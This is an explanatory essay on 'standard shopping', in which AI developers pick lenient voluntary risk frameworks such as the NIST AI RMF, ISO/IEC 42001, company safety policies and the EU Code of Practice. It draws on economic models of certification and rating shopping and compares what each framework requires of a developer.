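# Standard shopping among voluntary AI risk frameworks

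## What is standard shopping, and which frameworks can an AI developer choose from?

An AI developer that wants to show it manages risk responsibly can say that it follows a published framework. Governments, standards bodies and developers have written such frameworks, and in most cases the law doesn't require a particular one. Standard shopping means choosing which standard to claim compliance with because it is easier to meet, and presenting the claim as proof of good practice. Customers, investors and legislators see the claim more often than the practice behind it, so a developer that meets an undemanding framework may earn as much trust as one that meets a strict one.

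A framework here is any published set of risk-management expectations that a developer can adopt or sign, whoever wrote it. Standards bodies use the word "standard" more narrowly. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), a study based on interviews with 50 standards experts, quotes the official definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Of the four kinds of framework that matter most here, only ISO/IEC 42001 meets this definition.

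### The four kinds of framework

The oldest of the four is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency within the US Department of Commerce. Congress directed NIST in a 2020 act to write the framework, and the agency released it on 26 January 2023 after public drafts and workshops. NIST intended it for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, whatever its size or sector, and added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. The framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure, manage). Use is voluntary, and organisations may apply the functions "in varying degrees and capacities". NIST neither audits nor certifies them. The agency is now revising the text, and in July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation,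 climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how safe a given product is. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, a company must assign roles, set up risk processes and keep improving them. The ITU concludes that large technology companies have disproportionate influence over what AI standards contain, because they can afford to send staff to standards committees for long hours, while small firms and civil-society groups mostly cannot. An auditor can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, and a companion document, ISO/IEC 42006, sets the competence requirements for auditors.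 Accreditation is the separate approval that lets an auditor issue these certificates.

Developers also write their own safety policies, stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Companies began publishing these policies in 2023, and in May 2024 leading developers signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary and include a promise to publish such a policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published one. Each company writes the policy it must follow, and so far few outsiders check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, attributes the shortage of external assessment partly to the fact that most policies are new, public information is scarce, and no standardised external audit exists.

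The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models is the only one of the four frameworks directly backed by a binding law. The EU AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Legislators worded these duties broadly and left the detail to a code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act. The main point of contention in the drafting was outside evaluation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the final code requires signatories to bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can find no adequate expert. Industry objected that this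 went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework".

Developers can choose from more than these four frameworks. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) analysed 517 entries in a public database of AI standards, though some are successive versions of the same document. New frameworks also keep appearing. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A developer could claim to follow that framework, and outsiders could not check the claim against the text.

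### What standard shopping is not

Standard shopping is easy to confuse with regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging one's affairs to fall under the more lenient of several binding rules or supervisors. For example, a company might move its data processing to a country with weaker privacy law. A standard shopper remains under the same laws and chooses among frameworks it is free to ignore. The distinction is less clear where a law rewards companies for following a voluntary framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?*, a 2026 survey of US state law, finds that following the same framework carries different legal weight in Colorado, Texas, California, New York and Montana, so the choice of a voluntary framework can also change a company's legal position.

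Forum shopping means choosing the institution that will decide or negotiate a matter, as when a government takes a dispute to the international body most likely to side with it. Standard shopping happens later, when the frameworks already exist and a company chooses which to cite.

A standard shopper's claim to follow a framework may be true in every detail but still mislead people into concluding that the developer manages risk well. Such a claim is harder to attack than a false claim of compliance, which an auditor or a court can in principle expose by comparing the developer's conduct with the framework's text.

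The definition also includes a motive, which is hard to observe. A developer that seeks an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because its corporate customers require one by contract is not shopping, even if the certificate was the easiest credential available, but another developer may seek the same certificate because it is easy to get. An outsider who suspects shopping therefore has to infer the motive from whether a more demanding framework covered the same activity, whether the developer avoided it, and whether the developer then used its easier credential to answer a question that the credential doesn't address.

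### From ethics shopping to forum shopping

The idea entered AI policy when the field had many ethics codes and few rules. In March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, warned in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* that a patchwork of regulation could lead to "ethics shopping", in which AI work moves to regions with lower ethical standards. This is closer to regulatory arbitrage than to standard shopping.

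Ben Wagner, a technology-policy scholar in Vienna, adopted the phrase later that year, crediting the group, and applied it to the choice of frameworks. Wagner (2018) argued in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that companies and governments were treating ethics as the soft alternative to law. One of his examples was a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Wagner does not define ethics-shopping, but he proposes six minimum conditions for telling serious frameworks from empty ones, including outside participation, independent oversight and a clear statement of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law. The condition most relevant to shopping is a stable list of standards with a plausible justification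 for including some values and omitting others, so a developer that changed its list for convenience would not meet it.

In *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019), Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, cited a count of more than 70 sets of recommendations on AI ethics from the previous two years and feared that they would create a "market of principles and values". He defined digital ethics shopping as the malpractice of choosing, adapting or revising principles, codes, frameworks or similar standards to fit existing behaviour and so justify it afterwards, instead of measuring the behaviour against a public standard and improving it. Floridi distinguished this from "ethics bluewashing", his term for misleading claims and superficial measures, but he expected the two to go together, since a company can pick the principles that suit it and then advertise them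 widely.

Floridi conceded that he and his colleagues had compared the documents and found that much of the variety was in wording, with little difference in content. If so, a company gains less by switching than the count of 70 suggests, which weakens his case. Floridi replied that loose and redundant wording still makes shopping possible, because each company can read the principles in its own way and outsiders then struggle to tell whether two companies follow the same ones. He proposed a single authoritative text, and thought the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines, which he had helped to write, came closest to it.

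In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp (2020) turned from companies to institutions, using the history of treaties and international organisations to ask whether one global body should govern AI. Forum shopping, in their account, includes moving to another venue, abandoning one, creating a new one, and working across several to make them compete. It sometimes benefits powerful states, as when developed states resisted attempts to deal with intellectual property at the UN's trade and development conference and moved the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then the World Trade Organization, overruling the protests of developing states. It can also break a deadlock, as when campaigners against landmines left a slow negotiation and obtained the Ottawa Treaty. Cihon, Maas and Kemp expected a decentralised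 system to enable forum shopping in AI, but left open whether that would help or hurt overall.

More recent writers have applied the term to a company's choice of documents. The ITU warns of "forum-shopping risks" because firms face many different unofficial industry frameworks, which are produced faster than the formal standards and exist alongside them. Its source is Roberts and Ziosi, so the two count as one piece of evidence. Their interviewees attributed the low uptake of international AI standards partly to industry groups and government institutes publishing guidance and benchmarks that serve much the same purpose. This shows that substitutes exist and that companies use formal standards less because of them, but not that companies prefer the substitutes for being easier, since a preference for speed or technical relevance would produce the same pattern.

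### Five forms the choice can take

Several different decisions fall under standard shopping, and a developer may combine them.

- Picking one framework among several: a developer obtains an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, declines to sign the EU code, and answers questions about dangerous capabilities by pointing to the certificate.
- Selective adoption: a developer signs one chapter of the EU code and leaves the others unsigned.
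- Writing one's own: a developer sets a risk threshold in its own safety policy, stays below it, and reports that it has complied.
- Picking the verifier: a developer approaches several certification bodies and hires the one that will ask for the least evidence.
- Asking one authority to accept another's framework: a developer asks a US state to treat its signature on the EU code as satisfying the state's own law. When the authority agrees, lawyers speak of substituted compliance.

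Each of these can be innocent. A chapter may not apply to the developer's products, and a company at the frontier may have to write its own policy because no suitable one exists. Picking the verifier looks the most suspect, but even there the incentives are mixed. Schiff thinks companies and auditors may both drift towards lower and simpler standards, but that this would be short-sighted because customers couldn't use an easy pass to tell good performers from bad.

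### Two hypotheses

On one view, having many frameworks makes it easier to get away with the laxest practices. Adoption is voluntary, so each developer takes the framework that demands least change. Outsiders cannot rank the frameworks, so they give similar credit for each, and developers that meet a strict one do extra work that goes unrewarded. Schiff makes much of this argument, writing that organisations have "ample freedom to cherry-pick" frameworks or convenient parts of them, and that the more serious ones find it harder to stand out. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) adds a political motive, arguing that companies present safety techniques such as evaluations as proactive measures to steer regulators away from mandatory rules and towards voluntary standards. But that argument is about the contest between law and voluntary action, and applies only indirectly to the choice among voluntary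 frameworks.

On the other view, the frameworks do different jobs and developers mostly adopt them together. A certificate reassures corporate buyers, a safety policy addresses the dangers of a company's most capable models, and signing the EU code helps a company comply with a European law. CEPA, another Washington think tank, describes ISO/IEC 42001 and a new European standard for high-risk AI systems as overlapping but not interchangeable, and expects companies to adopt both. This is a forecast, and it concerns two documents that were designed for separate purposes. NIST says on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that it intends the framework to support others' risk-management efforts, and it publishes tables that map its text onto other frameworks. Schiff also accepts that some variety is useful, since AI serves many sectors with different needs.

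The content of the frameworks gives mixed evidence on how much a developer can gain from standard shopping. CSIS compared nine documents, including state bills, the EU code's safety chapter and the Seoul commitments, and found that all of them include a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. This agreement on method leaves a developer less to gain from choosing one framework over another. But the documents differ widely on which models and harms the measures should cover, and the two lightest are the Seoul commitments and a proposal by the AI developer Anthropic. CSIS interprets the lighter touch as a preference for flexibility, not necessarily a wish to do less on safety.

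If frameworks act as substitutes, a developer that has one credential will tend to skip the others, and developers with weak practices will mostly choose the easiest. If they act as complements, the same developers will hold several and cite each for its own purpose. A mixture is possible, since a developer with three credentials can still cite the easiest when a question calls for the hardest. Data on which organisations adopt which standards would settle part of this, but Roberts and Ziosi found no such public dataset when they did their interviews. The evidence has to come from individual companies' certificates, signatures and published policies.

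## When does a choice of standards weaken the claim to meet one?

Economists have studied the same kind of choice by bond sellers, sponsors of technical standards and makers of green products. Their models show when a choice of standards misleads an audience, and when it does little damage or even helps. In the simplest case, the choice can mislead even if no standard is lax and no assessor is dishonest.

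### Publishing only the best result

Suppose several assessors each score a developer's risk management, and each score is the true quality plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of s, which is roughly the typical size of an error. A developer that names one assessor in advance and publishes the resulting score will report its true quality on average, but one that collects n scores and publishes only the highest will, on average, overstate it.

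The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. Since the average is unbiased, publishing the higher score overstates the result by half the average gap. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the gap averages 2s/√π, so the average overstatement is s/√π, or about 0.56s. It rises to 0.85s with three scores and 1.16s with five. On a 100-point scale where s is 10 points, a developer that pays for five assessments and publishes only the highest score will look, on average, nearly 12 points better than it is.

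The best-known example is credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled shopping for credit ratings, assuming that the agencies report honestly. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro note in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010) that noisier ratings in that model give issuers (the sellers of the debt) more opportunity to exploit naive investors. This is consistent with the formula above, in which the overstatement grows in proportion to s.

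A reader who knows that the developer had two scores and published the higher can subtract 0.56s. The corrected score has a typical error of 0.83s, compared with s for a single score and 0.71s for the average of both scores. Readers can't make this correction when they don't know how many scores the developer collected. If they assume it was one, they will overrate a developer that collected several and published the highest. If they discount every published score to be safe, they will also mark down a developer that asked for a single assessment and published it.

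Most frameworks yield a pass or nothing, so a pass/fail example fits AI better. Suppose there are four equally strict frameworks and half of all developers are adequate. An adequate developer passes each framework 90% of the time and an inadequate one 20% of the time, with each result independent of the others. Out of 1,000 developers, 450 of the 500 adequate ones and 100 of the 500 inadequate ones will pass a framework named in advance. A developer that passes therefore has an 82% chance of being adequate (450 out of 550).

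If developers can choose a framework after seeing which ones they meet, they can say "we meet at least one recognised framework". An adequate developer can almost always say this. An inadequate developer has a 0.8 chance of failing each framework and fails all four 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so 59% of inadequate developers can say it too. The listener's confidence that the developer is adequate drops to 63%, which is still above the 50% it was before hearing any claim.

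| Claim | Adequate developers able to make it | Inadequate developers able to make it | Chance that the claimant is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes one framework named in advance | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Passes at least one of four | over 99.9% | 59% | 63% |
| Passes at least three of four | 95% | 3% | 97% |
| Passes all four | 66% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Passing one framework chosen freely from four decent ones is thus about as informative as passing a single lax one that 59% of inadequate developers would pass. With ten frameworks, 89% of inadequate developers would pass at least one, and the claim would raise the listener's confidence only to 53%. Requiring a developer to pass all four makes the claim nearly certain, but 34% of adequate developers then fail. Requiring three of the four makes the claim only slightly less certain, and only 5% of adequate developers fail.

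The example also shows how much a developer gains by hiding its failures. If the listener learned that a developer had tried all four frameworks and passed exactly one, the chance that it was adequate would be below 1%. Certifiers often keep such failures secret. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) gives three reasons. Applicants want to avoid the stigma of rejection, secrecy can increase a certifier's market power by adding stigma to lower-tier certificates, and publishing the names of failed applicants does not help distinguish good applicants from bad ones.

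All these figures assume that the frameworks make independent mistakes, which real frameworks probably don't. The nine documents that CSIS compared share the same basic method, so a developer that gets an undeserved pass on one may well get one on the next. If the mistakes matched perfectly, every developer would pass all four frameworks or none, and every row of the table would look like the top one. A developer would gain nothing by shopping, and a listener would learn nothing extra by demanding four passes. If the four frameworks instead give one shared verdict half the time and independent verdicts the other half, "at least one" gives 71% confidence and "all four" gives 89%. Correlated errors also reduce the overstatement in scores. If any two errors have a correlation of r, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1−r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

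### When the assessor depends on the applicant

It is optimistic to assume that assessors are honest if the applicant pays them. In Bolton and colleagues' model, an issuer sells an investment that is good with probability one half. A good investment never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability d. A rating agency examines the investment and receives a private signal of its quality, which is correct with probability e, where e is between one half and one. The agency offers the issuer a rating, and the issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. No issuer buys a bad rating, so the agency earns nothing by offering one.

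A share t of investors are trusting and take ratings at face value. The others are sophisticated. They know what the agency and the issuer stand to gain, and they recognize an inflated rating. Investors buy two units of an investment they think is good and one unit otherwise. Let V₁ be the price per unit that investors will pay if they believe a good rating, and V₀ the price per unit they will pay without a rating. With a good rating, the issuer can sell two units to each trusting investor, for 2tV₁ in total, instead of one unit to everybody for V₀. The difference, 2tV₁ − V₀, is the most that an inflating agency can charge.

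The agency also has a reputation to lose. Call R the future profit that disappears if investors catch it inflating. They catch it only when the investment defaults, and after a bad signal the chance of a default is e × d, because the investment must really be bad and must then fail. The agency therefore inflates its ratings when

2tV₁ − V₀ > e × d × R

Rating inflation is more likely when more investors are trusting and defaults are rarer, so Bolton and colleagues expect it in booms. Better analysis by the agency (a higher e) could increase or reduce inflation, since it raises both the price of a good rating and the chance of exposure.

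In this model, competition between agencies usually makes matters worse. Suppose two honest agencies are each right 80% of the time. They disagree in 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). When they disagree, their signals cancel out, and the chance that the investment is good returns to one half. The issuer publishes only the good rating, and trusting investors believe the chance is 80%. With a single honest agency, the issuer has no second rating to choose from. Bolton and colleagues prove that one honest agency produces a larger total gain for issuers, agencies and investors than two do, even though two gather more information, provided that trusting investors make up a large enough share of the market.

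Competition can sometimes keep agencies honest, however, and two honest agencies do better than one that inflates. A second good rating adds less than the first, so each agency has less to gain by inflating. But competition has this effect only when few investors are trusting and the second rating adds little information. The effect also disappears in a two-period version of the model, where an agency that damages its reputation loses later sales. In that version, one agency inflates under the same condition as two, and one always does at least as well as two. If a regulator instead requires the issuer to buy both ratings, the agencies have no reason to inflate and the issuer cannot hide the worse result.

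The model's weak point is its assumption that trusting investors never learn. *The Credibility of Certifiers* analyses a certifier that sells inflated certificates and whose buyers, in equilibrium, work out what it is doing. The certifier earns less than it would if it could commit to honesty. On that view, an audience with experience of a framework will discount it, and the inflation mainly hurts those who sell or hold the certificate. However, Mahenc (2015), in *Honest versus Misleading Certification*, finds that when buyers can't observe environmental quality, certification can be honest only if the certifier cares more about social welfare than about profit.

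An audience learns faster when it sees failures more often. Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default investors can tell for certain whether the rating agency lied, an assumption they call somewhat extreme. It is more extreme for AI, because poor risk management may cause no visible accident for years. If an accident did happen, outsiders would struggle to trace it to a lenient auditor. In the model's terms, the chance of exposure would be small, so an auditor would stay strict only if its reputation were very valuable.

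### Why a weak applicant may need the strict certifier

Both agencies in the ratings model apply the same kind of test, but the certifiers in Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (2006) differ in how much they sympathise with the applicant. The applicant, called the sponsor, owns an idea or a technology and needs others to adopt it. The sponsor picks a certifier, which examines the offering and may endorse it, sometimes only after demanding a lower price or a design change. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse, but its endorsement persuades more users.

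Suppose, to illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, that buyers will use a product only if they are at least 80% sure it is adequate. A friendly certifier passes 99% of adequate products and 50% of inadequate ones, while a strict certifier passes 70% and 5%. If buyers are already 70% sure of a well-known developer's product, a friendly certificate raises that to 82%, and the developer has an 84% chance of getting one. A strict certificate would raise buyers' confidence more than the developer needs, and the developer would get one only about half the time. If buyers are 50% sure of an unknown developer's product, a friendly certificate raises that only to 66%, which is too low. That developer has to try for the strict certificate, which would raise buyers' confidence to 93% but which it has only a 38% chance of getting.

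In theory, the more attractive a sponsor's offering, the friendlier the certifier it picks and the less it concedes to users. An easy credential therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a developer has something to hide, because a developer with a strong reputation has good reason to choose one. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, examined the procedures of bodies that set technical standards and found the same pattern, with better standards tending to come from bodies friendlier to sponsors.

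Lerner and Tirole are also sceptical about intervention. In their model, regulation cannot improve on private choices when the offering is mildly attractive, and partial regulation reduces welfare when it is attractive. But these results rest on the demanding assumption that users know how strict each certifier is. The applicant in the model is unsure of its own quality, so it cannot simply pick the hardest test it is certain to pass.

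### When the audience cannot rank the standards

Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2010), in *Label Confusion*, drop the assumption that users know the standards. Consumers in their model see an environmental label on a product and must estimate both how good the product is and how demanding the label is. A fuel-economy label on a large SUV makes people think better of the car but worse of the label. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about refusing to join any club that would have him as a member. Firms with bad reputations therefore gain little from a label, although they need one most. An unknown developer could win people over by passing the strict test in Lerner and Tirole's model, but not in this one, because its audience doesn't know that the test was strict.

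Consumers learn less from a label when they don't know which standard it represents. Suppose quality and the standard are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of each other. Without a label, the average squared error of a consumer's estimate of quality is 1/12. A label with a known standard reduces it, on average, to 1/24. A label with an unknown standard reduces it only to 1/18, if every eligible firm uses the label.

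When consumers can't tell the easy standards from the hard ones, a label shows only that the firm has met the easiest of them, so labels become less informative as their number grows. In the uniform case, the expected quality of a labelled product is 0.67 when there is one label. Extending the calculation gives 0.58 for four labels, and the figure falls towards 0.50, the average for all products, as more are added. Harbaugh and colleagues prove that the information in a label goes to zero as the number of standards rises. They also show that a reputable firm can make a label more credible by adopting it, so disreputable firms have reason to adopt whatever labels the reputable ones use.

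They think their model suits consumer markets better than markets for raw materials, where professional buyers have strong reasons to learn what each standard means. The audience for AI frameworks is probably divided in the same way. A bank's purchasing department can read an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate closely and ask what it leaves out, while a newspaper reader who hears that a developer "follows international standards" will rarely ask. The model also assumes that quality is fixed, so it leaves out the main hope for voluntary standards, that firms will improve to meet them.

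### When rival standards adjust to each other

*Competing Environmental Labels* (Fischer and Lyon, 2014) models a market with two labels, in which firms do improve. An environmental group runs one label and sets its standard to get the most total improvement. An industry association runs the other and sets its standard to get the most profit for the industry. A firm can make its production greener by an amount x, at a cost of c per unit of improvement, and c differs from firm to firm. Buyers understand the labels perfectly and pay more for a stricter one, though each further unit of improvement adds less to the price.

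In their worked example, c is spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.1 and the price premium is the natural logarithm of 1 + x. If the group has the only label, it requires an improvement of 9, and 15.6% of firms join. If the association has the only label, it requires 2.16, and 43.2% join. Multiplying the standard by the share of firms that join gives an average improvement per firm of 1.40 under the group's label and 0.94 under the association's.

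When both labels exist, the group keeps its standard at 9 and the association loosens its standard to 1.53. A firm with a unit cost of 0.2 would make a profit of 0.50 from the strict label (a premium of 2.30 minus a cost of 1.80) and 0.62 from the easy label (0.93 minus 0.31). It switches to the easy label, and its improvement falls from 9 to 1.53. A firm with a unit cost of 0.5 would lose money on the strict label and did nothing before, but now it joins the easy label and improves by 1.53. The share of firms with the strict label drops to 8.4%, and 42.3% choose the easy label. The losses and gains in improvement cancel exactly, so the average remains 1.40.

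That exact balance holds whenever costs are spread evenly across firms. For other cost patterns, Fischer and Lyon's simulations gave mixed results. Competition between the labels tended to reduce the total improvement when firms' costs were similar, because both labels drew on the same firms. It tended to help when a few specialists could improve cheaply and most firms could not, because the easy label attracted firms that the strict one would never reach. Whenever the environmental group responded to competition by loosening its own standard, the environment ended up worse off than with the group's label alone. Industry profits were always higher with two labels than with the industry label alone.

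These moderate results depend on buyers paying more for strictness. Suppose instead that buyers paid 0.93 for either label and neither standard changed. Even the firm with the lowest cost, 0.1, would earn 0.77 from the easy label and only 0.03 from the strict one. Every firm that certified would choose the easy label, and the average improvement would fall from 1.40 to 0.77. A law that gives firms the same protection for following any recognised framework also offers a flat reward.

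Fischer and Lyon acknowledge other simplifications. Their model assumes that the price of one label does not depend on what the other label stands for, that each body offers only one standard, and that the environmental group cannot campaign against its rival. It also leaves out governments, whose aims might differ from those of both bodies.

### Pledges in a race

None of these models includes a race between developers. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models one, but with a single pledge and no choice among standards. Two teams compete for a large prize. Precautions reduce a team's payoff at every step, while a team that skips them moves faster but may lose everything in a disaster. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, then at disaster risks between 33% and 78% both teams would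 be better off if both took precautions, but competition pushes them to skip them. Below 33%, the gains from speed outweigh the risk, and punishing every team that skips precautions would do harm.

Han and colleagues then let teams promise each other that they will be careful. A penalty slows down any team that breaks its promise, but teams that never promised face no penalty. In the dangerous range, this produces more caution than punishment without promises does, and at lower risk it leaves fast teams free to innovate. So a voluntary commitment can work if teams are penalized for breaking it.

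Letting teams choose their pledges would weaken that mechanism. Some of the simulated teams promise to be careful and then aren't, and the penalty can apply to them because everyone agrees on what the promise meant. If teams could write their own pledges, a careless team could promise only what it was already doing. It would keep its word and escape the penalty, and its rival would learn nothing about its conduct.

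### Conditions under which shopping does harm

Shopping can do some damage when only one of the following conditions holds, but they are worse in combination.

- The benefit of a claim does not vary with the strictness of the framework. Developers then have no reason to choose a stricter framework than the easiest that counts, even if they could meet a stricter one cheaply. Where customers or regulators give more credit for stricter frameworks, some developers will go on choosing them.
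- The audience cannot tell the frameworks apart. Each new framework then dilutes the value of those that already exist, and a developer with no reputation cannot earn one by passing a hard test. Expert buyers may escape this condition while voters and journalists do not, so the same certificate can inform one audience and mislead another.
- Failures stay hidden. Outsiders cannot discount a published pass correctly without knowing how many attempts preceded it. With AI frameworks the problem is often that nobody records an attempt at all: a developer that has not signed a code or sought a certificate may have judged that it would fail, or may never have considered it.
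- The verified pay the verifier, above all when payment depends on a favourable result. Among the main AI frameworks this bears most directly on ISO/IEC 42001 and its outside auditors. A developer that assesses itself has no auditor to corrupt, but its audience also loses the one check in the ratings model that could hold inflation back, an outside firm with a reputation to protect.

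## What do the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU codes ask of a developer?

Only an audience that knows what each framework requires can give an organisation extra credit for choosing a strict one. Under the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU code for general-purpose AI, an organisation looks for risks, assesses them, responds to them and keeps records. The three differ in what the organisation has to assess, who decides how much risk is too much, and whether an outsider checks the result.

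A hypothetical case helps to compare these frameworks. A developer is about to release a new chatbot model. Its testers find that the model gives beginners some help with one step of making a biological weapon, and they disagree about how much that help matters. Management wants to release the model on schedule.

### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is the part of the framework that users apply. It groups 72 outcomes into 19 categories under the four functions. Each outcome describes a state the organisation should reach but doesn't specify how to reach it.

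Govern covers the organisation itself. Its outcomes include an inventory of AI systems, clear lines of responsibility, staff training, and executives who take responsibility for decisions about risk. Map covers context. The organisation works out what a system is for, who will use it, which laws apply, what harm it could do and how likely that harm is. It should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

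The Measure function covers testing. The organisation starts with the most significant risks and documents any that it will not or cannot measure. It evaluates the system for reliability, safety, security, privacy, fairness and several other qualities, and keeps testing once the system is in use. Under Manage, the organisation decides whether development or deployment should proceed, ranks the risks and responds to them. It can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk.

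The developer in the example would record the weapons risk under Map, test for it under Measure and choose a response under Manage. How strict this is depends on two of the 72 outcomes. In one, the organisation sets and documents its own risk tolerance, and in the other it demonstrates that the system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed that tolerance. A developer that documents a high tolerance can therefore meet the safety outcome with a model that a more cautious developer would hold back.

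NIST chose this arrangement deliberately. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", according to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), because acceptable risk depends heavily on the application. NIST says organisations should follow any limits that laws or professional rules already set, and define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves where none exist. The nearest thing to a fixed limit, in the same chapter, is that development and deployment should stop where catastrophic risks are present until the organisation can manage them sufficiently. But NIST leaves the organisation to judge whether a risk is catastrophic, so the example developer, whose testers disagree, could conclude that its risk is not.

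Users may also adopt the framework selectively, applying only some of the categories. A small clinic that buys scheduling software, for example, has little reason to work through all 72 outcomes. But a company that applies all 72 and a company that applies a dozen can both truthfully say they use the NIST framework, and neither is breaking its rules.

Outside checking is optional too. The relevant outcome calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. NIST issues no certificate and sets no pass mark. A consultant can assess a company against the framework, but NIST does not approve the result. NIST also warns that using the framework will not, on its own, give an organisation the right incentives.

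### The generative AI profile and the revision

NIST's supplement on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is more specific. It shares its main title with the framework and is also known as NIST AI 600-1. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, from confidently stated false answers to easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each risk, NIST suggests actions tied to outcomes in the core.

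Several of these bear directly on the example. NIST suggests that a developer:

- write a plan for testing weapons-related and offensive cyber capabilities before it builds a highly capable model;
- set minimum thresholds that a model must meet before anyone approves its release;
- prepare a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable;
- commission independent evaluations in proportion to the risk;
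- protect staff who report, on reasonable grounds, a specific danger to public safety.

A developer that followed all these suggestions would have a serious safety programme. But each organisation decides which of them apply and sets its own thresholds. NIST also limited the profile to risks for which evidence existed in mid-2024, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced systems. The profile's 12 risks do not include loss of human control over an AI system, which signatories of the EU code must assess.

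NIST has not yet finished the revision that the White House ordered in July 2025. The ordered deletions most obviously cover the Govern category on workforce diversity, and could also cover the Measure outcome on environmental impact and the profile's material on false information. None of these passages affects the user's freedom to set its own risk tolerance.

In February 2026, ten industry groups, including the American Bankers Association and the technology association TechNet, asked the Commerce Secretary to keep the NIST framework, according to Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026). Lobbyists told Axios that they expected a new version soon and feared that a broad rewrite would disrupt compliance work that companies had already paid for.

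In the autumn of 2026, the January 2023 version of NIST's framework was still the one a developer could claim to follow. In August the online copy of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) still carried a notice that a revision was in progress, and *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's renamed topic page on AI, still listed the framework after an update on 30 September. Meanwhile, NIST has published related material. In April it released a concept note for a profile aimed at operators of critical infrastructure, and in August it published a draft on how to test AI systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), with comments open until 6 October. NIST plans to change the first digit of the framework's version number for major revisions and the second for minor ones. Once a successor appears, readers will not know which version a developer follows unless the developer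 names it.

### ISO/IEC 42001

To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an organisation must be audited and must meet clauses 4 to 10 of the standard. Annex A lists 38 controls, meaning specific safeguards or procedures, and the organisation may leave some out if it gives reasons.

The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 follow the same pattern as ISO's standards for quality and information security. The organisation defines its circumstances and the scope of its management system (clause 4). Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities (clause 5). The organisation plans how to handle risk (clause 6), provides trained people and keeps documents (clause 7), and carries out the plan (clause 8). It monitors the results, audits itself and reports to management (clause 9), then corrects failures and keeps improving (clause 10).

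Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001 matters most for the example. The organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assess its risks against them and choose treatments. It must also carry out an impact assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. Designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains. The standard sets no limit on that risk. The developer in the example would satisfy the clause if it assessed the weapons risk by its own documented method, found the risk acceptable by its own documented criteria and obtained the right manager's approval.

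The controls in Annex A fall into nine areas: AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for users and other interested parties, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. One control requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate an AI system and by what criteria, but doesn't specify a test or a score.

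After choosing its treatments, the organisation compares its controls with Annex A and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and gives reasons for each inclusion and exclusion. Many exclusions are sensible. For example, a company that only uses other firms' models may not need the controls on development. But an organisation can also exclude a control because its own risk assessment found no need for it, so a shallow assessment can justify a short list. An auditor should notice if the reasons contradict the assessment, but has less evidence to work from if the assessment overlooked a danger. Customers can ask to see the statement, but the organisation need not publish it.

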